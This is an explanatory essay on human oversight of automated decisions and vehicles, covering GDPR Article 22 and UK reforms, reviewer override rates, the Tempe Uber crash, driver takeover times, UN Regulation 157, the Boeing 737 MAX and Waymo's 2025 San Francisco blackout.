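In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR by rewriting it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act was a separate measure and did not change Article 22. The GDPR proposal still appears to be pending, in which case the existing wording continues to apply.

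### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied to new decisions since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
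|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health records |
| Main safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| If a person took a real part | Article 22 does not apply | The specific safeguards do not apply |

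The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced the new articles, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not require a minimum time per case or a record of what the reviewer read. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* noted while the bill was before Parliament. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

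The campaign group Big Brother Watch told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Act makes some useful automation easier, and people keep the right to human intervention after a decision. But a lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary before using it, so it is left more to applicants to challenge decisions they think are wrong.

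The safeguards also stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) argues that an older rule of public law can partly fill this gap. In *Tameside* (1976), the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform. He doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, but he had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers' help. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right question.

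Huq would apply this duty to the AI system as well as the individual case. An official who relies heavily on a fraud score would need to know whether the system was suitable for that kind of claim and how reliable it was. This would address a weakness in the Uber ruling, because an interview cannot reveal that a system is wrong about a whole group of people. But the courts would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The duty applies only to public bodies, so it would not help someone dismissed by a private company.

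### The Joint Committee's report

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a new AI law and regulator. The committee warns that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and gives the example of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) calls for stronger rules on automated decisions and says that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view, and the practical power to do so in the time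 available.

Whether the reviewer judged the case independently is a better test than whether they opened the file, but independence is difficult to achieve when the reviewer sees the software's score first. Experiments on automation bias suggest that knowing about a system's weaknesses does not reliably stop people from deferring to it. Caseworkers could record a provisional decision before seeing the score, at least in a sample of cases, so that the organisation can check how often they change their decisions after seeing it.

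The committee's recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that it made no commitments by the deadline.

### What reviewers do in deployed systems

Legal tests of meaningful involvement assume that reviewers sometimes disagree with the software. In three well-known systems, they seem to have done so rarely.

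In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A job centre clerk asked questions, a computer calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found part of the legal basis for profiling unconstitutional in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

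In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. The Eticas Foundation reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases. They could raise it but not lower it, so the low rate of change partly reflects the system's rules. That restriction is defensible because underestimating the danger could lead to a victim's death, but it also prevented officers from correcting a risk level that was too high.

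In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American insurer Cigna used software to identify claims that did not match its list of approved tests and treatments for a diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Patients sued later that year, alleging that the doctors had not carried out the individual medical reviews they were due. Cigna replied that the software was a simple tool for processing routine claims faster, that it did not use AI, and that these claims were reviewed after patients had received treatment. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of one lawsuit to continue, but the allegations remain unproven.

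Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's average, if right, is strong evidence that doctors were not examining individual cases. Cigna could still argue that comparing two billing codes requires no medical judgement. The dispute would then be about whether patients were entitled to one. The Polish and Spanish figures measure how often reviewers changed a result, but not how carefully they considered the results they left unchanged.

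### Why a low override rate proves little

A careful clerk will agree with a system that is nearly always right. To interpret the Polish figure, one would have to know how many of the profiles were wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot be higher than

override rate ÷ error rate.

Suppose clerks changed 0.58% of the profiles, and every change was correct.

| Profiles that were wrong | Largest share of errors that clerks could have caught |
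|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% |

The override figure doesn't show whether the clerks were excellent reviewers or almost useless ones. It would also miss any cases where clerks got round a result they disagreed with in another way, such as by recording an answer differently before the computer calculated the profile.

A low override rate shows that the automated system has most of the influence, which is why the rate mattered in *SCHUFA*. If banks almost always follow a score, the score effectively determines who gets a loan, whether or not it is accurate. A court can therefore use the rate to identify where the real decision is made. But a low rate doesn't prove that loan officers are careless, so the court needs other evidence to judge the quality of human review.

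As with the radiologist, the value of the review depends on how often reviewers accept right results and how often they accept wrong ones. Reviewers who accept 99% of the right results and 98% of the wrong ones are hardly checking. If they instead accept only 30% of the wrong ones, their agreement is evidence that a result is right, even though they may still override very few results overall.

To test its human review, an organisation could give a random sample of finished cases, including accepted ones, to experienced people who have not seen the software's output. Several people should examine each case, because they may disagree about the right answer. A job centre could also insert a few fictional applicants with deliberately wrong profiles, provided no real person's benefits depended on the outcome.

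Records of what reviewers opened and how long they spent would help explain the results. For example, a clerk who never opens an applicant's work history cannot have noticed that the system overlooked ten years of experience. But time alone doesn't show how careful a review was, because someone can leave a file open without reading it, and an expert may spot an obvious error in seconds.

Successful appeals provide further evidence, but only about people who complain. ProPublica reported that Cigna, when planning to reject claims for one test, expected about 5% of patients to appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, the company would still know very little about the other 95%.

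Later events can be just as hard to interpret. According to the New York Times in 2024, a judicial review of 98 killings in Spain found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is a serious warning, but the low-risk groups contain many more women, so some killings would occur there even if the ranking were good. If police protect a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. To find out whether officers could have done better, investigators would have to examine the files as they stood at the time, including those on women who came to no harm.

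### Reopening a decision and undoing its effects

For automated decisions about people, restoring control means that someone reopens the decision and, if it was wrong, undoes its effects. Stopping the system does little for people it has already affected. If Uber closed a driver's account and then switched off its fraud software, the driver would still have no work.

To reopen a decision properly, the new reviewer needs the power to change it and a reason to reach a different answer if the facts support one. That normally means hearing from the person affected, who has to know that software played a part and why it reached its result. Running the same score again does not count as reconsidering the decision. The UK's rules for police data, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, address this by requiring anyone who assesses whether a person was meaningfully involved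 in the reconsideration to take into account how far profiling produced the new conclusion.

Courts can also order a company to reverse the consequences of an automated decision. In April 2021, in a different case from the one that reached the appeal court, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The court ruled by default, without a defence from Uber, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. It does show that a remedy could include what a driver would need: the account back, compensation for lost earnings, and the removal of the fraud label from Uber's records.

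Credit scores are harder to correct because copies spread. A bank may reverse its refusal while the credit agency sends the same faulty score to the next lender. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The agency therefore has to be involved, even if the customer complained only to the bank.

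Organisations normally have one month to respond to a request under Article 22 and can extend this by two months in complex cases. A driver could lose a season's income while waiting. Where there is no immediate danger, the company could keep the account open until a person has reviewed the case. If a passenger reports an assault, the company could reasonably suspend the driver at once and hold the review within days.

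Article 22 gives rights to individuals, so a successful complaint does not automatically help others affected by the same error. A reviewer who finds that the software misreads one type of trip should be able to have every similar case reopened, including those of drivers who never complained. Otherwise the company corrects the error only for people who know their rights and have time to use them.

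Some effects cannot be reversed. An insurer can pay a claim it wrongly refused, with interest, but the Spanish police cannot undo an attack on a woman they left without protection because of a low score. In such cases, an officer who has time to question the score has to review it before anyone acts on it.

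## Handing control back to a driver or pilot

A person may have to take over a moving car or aircraft within seconds, in the middle of a task that software has been doing, whereas an insurer or a job centre can usually wait while someone reopens a file. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after the company had relied on this kind of handover.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

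On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

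The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
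| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
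| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not predict that she might cross away from a crosswalk unless it had first classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

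Uber had suppressed the braking on purpose because its developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision needed very hard braking, the software waited a second to check the hazard or let the operator act, but it gave her no signal that this second had begun. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

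Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With the standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole drive, and she had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

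It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver both jobs and a tablet to make recording easier, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have noticed a hazard or discouraged the driver from watching television.

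Uber could have foreseen the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors rarely watched the in-car videos, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched hers. She had driven the same loop in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at spotting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer, the same difficulty Bainbridge described in process plants.

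### Who took the blame

The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

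The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already used the crash to illustrate what she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system, usually the nearest operator, absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

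Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Many news reports blamed the pilots. Elish points out that under American certification guidance, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so the only fault is the pilot's.

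Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The public heard of the accidents after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

The obvious objection in the Tempe case is that Vasquez did have control. She could have braked at any time, she knew phones were forbidden, and the NTSB thought that paying attention would probably have been enough. She had causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Some blame was fair, and Elish's concept would be less useful if it excused every operator who ignored the job.

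However, Uber decided how much depended on Vasquez. It switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, suppressed its own, removed the second operator and left her unsupervised in a monotonous job. Because only Vasquez was convicted, the criminal case gave other companies little reason to avoid those choices. Htin goes further in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, arguing that regulators who require a task people cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". That is too pessimistic about test driving, because companies can do a lot to keep operators attentive. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own.

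### How long drivers need

Vasquez was supposed to watch the road all the time. Engineers call this arrangement Level 2 when it occurs in an ordinary car with driver assistance. At Level 3, which some newer cars offer, drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them, so a designer has to know how much warning a driver needs.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

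The table gives some of the differences they found when a study compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Hearing a request rather than only seeing one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

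Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time available, which is not necessarily a problem. They may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they steer. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

The effect of practice is more worrying. Drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. In an experiment, the second request may come minutes after the first, but a driver on the road might go months without one. Experiments that average several takeovers could therefore make ordinary drivers look faster than they are.

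Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took about 29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, add in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that participants knew they were in an experiment and that the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

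A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The fast takeovers may not have caused these problems, since drivers may have reacted quickly because the situation was already dangerous. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to judge a handover only by how soon the driver touches the controls.

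The two reviews also disagree about what slows drivers in taking back control. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times in urgent situations and longer ones when drivers had to deal with other traffic. The newer review found the opposite on both points. The reviews covered different studies and may have defined urgency differently, so lawmakers cannot apply one figure from this research to every road.

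### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

Most takeover experiments measure the time until the driver first moves the wheel or pedals. That movement is only the start of a takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel without knowing that a motorcycle is overtaking on the left. The driver still has to find out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the takeover was needed.

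In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds examined how drivers resume control when automation switches off. They switched it off either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. Their gaze stayed erratic for longer when they had been looking away before the switch.

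At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so these delays correspond to long stretches of road.

| Period | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.72 seconds | 91 metres |
| Extra delay from a handheld device | 1.33 seconds | 44 metres |
| Ten-second warning | 10 seconds | 333 metres |
| Time to steady steering in the Leeds study | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,170 to 1,330 metres |

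A driver who takes over after ten seconds may travel most of another kilometre before steering normally, so a handover is a poor response to a hazard a few hundred metres ahead. Not every car needs 40 seconds' warning, however, because someone can drive adequately on an empty, straight road before their steering is fully steady.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, set legal rules for the Level 3 handover. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The systems were originally limited to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 countries that apply the regulation have been able to approve them for up to 130 km/h.

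The car first has to check that a driver is available. It must detect someone in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two other signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, must each have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car must warn the driver. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, a request to take over.

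The car also issues a transition demand when it nears the limits of what it can handle, such as the end of the motorway. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds, and the car must keep driving in the meantime. The car must also stop anything the driver was watching on its built-in screen. The regulation cannot do the same for a phone in the driver's hand, which is a weakness because handheld devices considerably slow drivers' responses.

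If the driver does not respond, the car performs what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start at once after a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 120 km/h, the car would cover 333 metres during the ten seconds and another 139 metres while braking at that rate:

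33.3 × 10 + 33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 472 metres.

The car would stop a little over 18 seconds after the demand that the driver take over. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. But a car's sensors may not detect a broken-down lorry 472 metres away. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent.

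The most important difference between Regulation 157 and Uber's test car is who handles a sudden emergency. Uber left the last second to the human, who was the slowest part of the system. Under Regulation 157, the machine handles sudden emergencies, the driver takes over for problems that allow at least some warning, and control returns to the machine if the driver fails to respond. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for failures that unfold in seconds.

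The regulation has two weaknesses in how it checks that a driver is ready to take over. Blinking and head movements show that the driver is awake, but not that they know what is happening on the road. The force needed to take over by turning the wheel depends partly on whether the car detects that the driver is looking ahead or at the mirrors. This is better evidence of readiness, but a driver can look at the road for a second without taking in much of it.

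The other weakness is that stopping may not be safe. The original version had the car slow down within its lane, and a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a serious hazard even with its lights flashing. The later version allows cars with the right equipment to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If there is no shoulder, or traffic blocks the way, the car may still stop in a live lane.

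### The driver's immunity in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, meaning that they can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Responsibility for the vehicle's driving passes to an authorised company, which the regulator can fine or order to make changes. The company can also lose its authorisation.

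Users-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, but sets no number of seconds. It also requires the car to deal safely with a user who fails to take over.

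The length of that period therefore determines who is liable as well as how safe the handover is. Suppose a car gives its driver ten seconds to take over. The driver puts down a phone, takes the wheel after eight seconds and hits a motorcyclist they had not seen. The driver was in control when they crashed, so the immunity would no longer cover their driving. A court could consider the difficult handover when judging how they drove, but a company that set the period too short would have shifted some of its own risk onto the customer.

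The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because her car needed constant monitoring and so would not have counted as self-driving under the Act. Ordinary Level 2 cars would not count either, and their drivers have to watch a system that seldom requires them to step in. Moral crumple zones are therefore most likely to persist where the law still requires someone to watch. The Act partly addresses this by restricting marketing that could make people think such cars drive themselves.

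The government plans to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet had to decide when a handover ended or whether the driver had enough time.

### The global rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which sets conditions for approving vehicles, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, meant for countries outside the UN approval system, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the UN Regulation as number 185.

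The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules start in January 2027. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each country's own rules, so American practice could take longer to change. A UN official told Xinhua that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States had all endorsed the regulation (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

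The new rules rely much more on evidence from manufacturers. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how they perform.

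A safety case suits vehicles that differ too much to share one set of numerical limits, including driverless cars with nobody on board to take over, which depend on remote staff for help. It is harder to check than a ten-second rule, because an inspector can time a transition demand with a stopwatch but has to understand the manufacturer's tests to judge whether a safety case's claims about how drivers will respond are correct. Data from cars in use should help, provided manufacturers record failed handovers as well as crashes.

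### The Boeing 737 MAX

The operator in the Tempe crash looked up too late to take over. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried for minutes to counteract the automation. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The software involved, called MCAS, followed fixed rules and had not learned from data. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft had been flying normally.

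Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots recognising the unwanted movement and beginning to correct it within about four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The stabiliser would therefore have moved about 1.1 degrees if a pilot reacted in four seconds, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took ten. According to a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

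The assumption also underestimated what pilots would face. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the unwanted stabiliser movement without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the real flights, the sensor's false readings also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude indications. The crews had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first. As with takeover times in cars, reactions measured in a simple test were a poor guide to how people would react in a complicated situation.

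After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to use two cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself. The Ethiopian crew did so about two minutes after take-off, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS next sent a command.

The pilots still could not fly the aircraft properly. MCAS had left the stabiliser pushing the nose down, and they had not fully corrected it before they used the switches. The switches cut power to the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, so they disabled the pilots' electric controls along with MCAS. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches turned off only the automatic commands.

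The crew's remaining option was to turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying very fast, which put a heavy load on the tail. The captain asked the first officer to try the wheel, and the first officer said it was not working. For about two and a half minutes, the crew held the nose up by pulling on their control columns. The flight data then show brief electric adjustments, which suggests that they had turned the power back on to use the motor. That also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

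The NTSB argued in its comments on the final Ethiopian report that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, which included correcting the stabiliser electrically before using the switches. It also argued that they should have reduced power. A flight the day before the Lion Air crash partly supports this. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

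So the switches could restore control only if the crew used them early enough, at a manageable speed and with the stabiliser close to the right position. An inspector who tested them on the ground would have found nothing wrong. Of the three actions that "restoring control" can mean, the Ethiopian crew managed to stop the system but could not take over its task.

The US government charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. It also charged one of the company's senior pilots, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request, after the company had agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. Boeing faced scrutiny that Uber had escaped in Arizona, but prosecutors won no criminal conviction of anyone responsible for the design.

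Before the MAX could fly again in the United States, the FAA required Boeing to change the software and airlines to train pilots in simulators. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose appears too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. The cutout switches remain, but a crew that is slow to use them should now still be able to control the aircraft.

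## Driverless fleets: the San Francisco blackout and California's response times

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. In an uncertain situation, its software can send a question to a remote assistant, an employee in a distant centre who helps many cars in turn. This works as long as few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to send more requests than its staff could keep up with.

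### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car would send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services.

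| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark; cars cross without notable problems |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal; answers slow down and some cars stand at intersections |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
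| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the surge began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but not to accept new ones.

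The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In those hours 829 Waymo cars drove in the area, so they averaged nearly two such stops each. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, for example, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

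Even the figure of 1,593 stops is imprecise. The CPUC counts a stop if the car could not proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total may include cars that were merely stuck in traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself.

In most of the remaining cases, someone had to fetch the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two cars that first responders moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

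The most serious harm came from a few cars that got in the way of emergency services. According to the Transportation Authority, there were at least three, and they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's first responder line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the company took its cars off the road after Mayor Daniel Lurie telephoned its chief executive and asked for this. A firefighter facing a blocked street can't rely on being able to call the chief executive directly.

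At first, experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off from the mobile network. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests instead. That fits what Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025), which was that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company could have foreseen the problem, since power cuts are common in California and a large one knocks out many traffic lights at once.

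### Whether a waiting car is in a safe state

Waymo's designers had treated waiting as the cautious choice. That may be right for a single car at a quiet junction, but a car that waits in a traffic lane can block everyone behind it.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within the conditions it is designed for. Smith wants the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", its term for a safe state, to include a minimum standard.

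The driverless truck company Aurora describes a different design in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This rule would be harder for a robotaxi to follow in a city, where there is often no hard shoulder. The robotaxi could still cross the junction or turn into a side street before stopping, provided its software can do so safely without help.

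### What remote assistants can and cannot do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer specific questions from the software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A specialist team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

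The word "advice" understates the assistants' role in the blackout. A car that asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited until someone replied. Its software could reject a bad answer, but the assistant was still in the loop for that decision because the car needed a reply before it could proceed.

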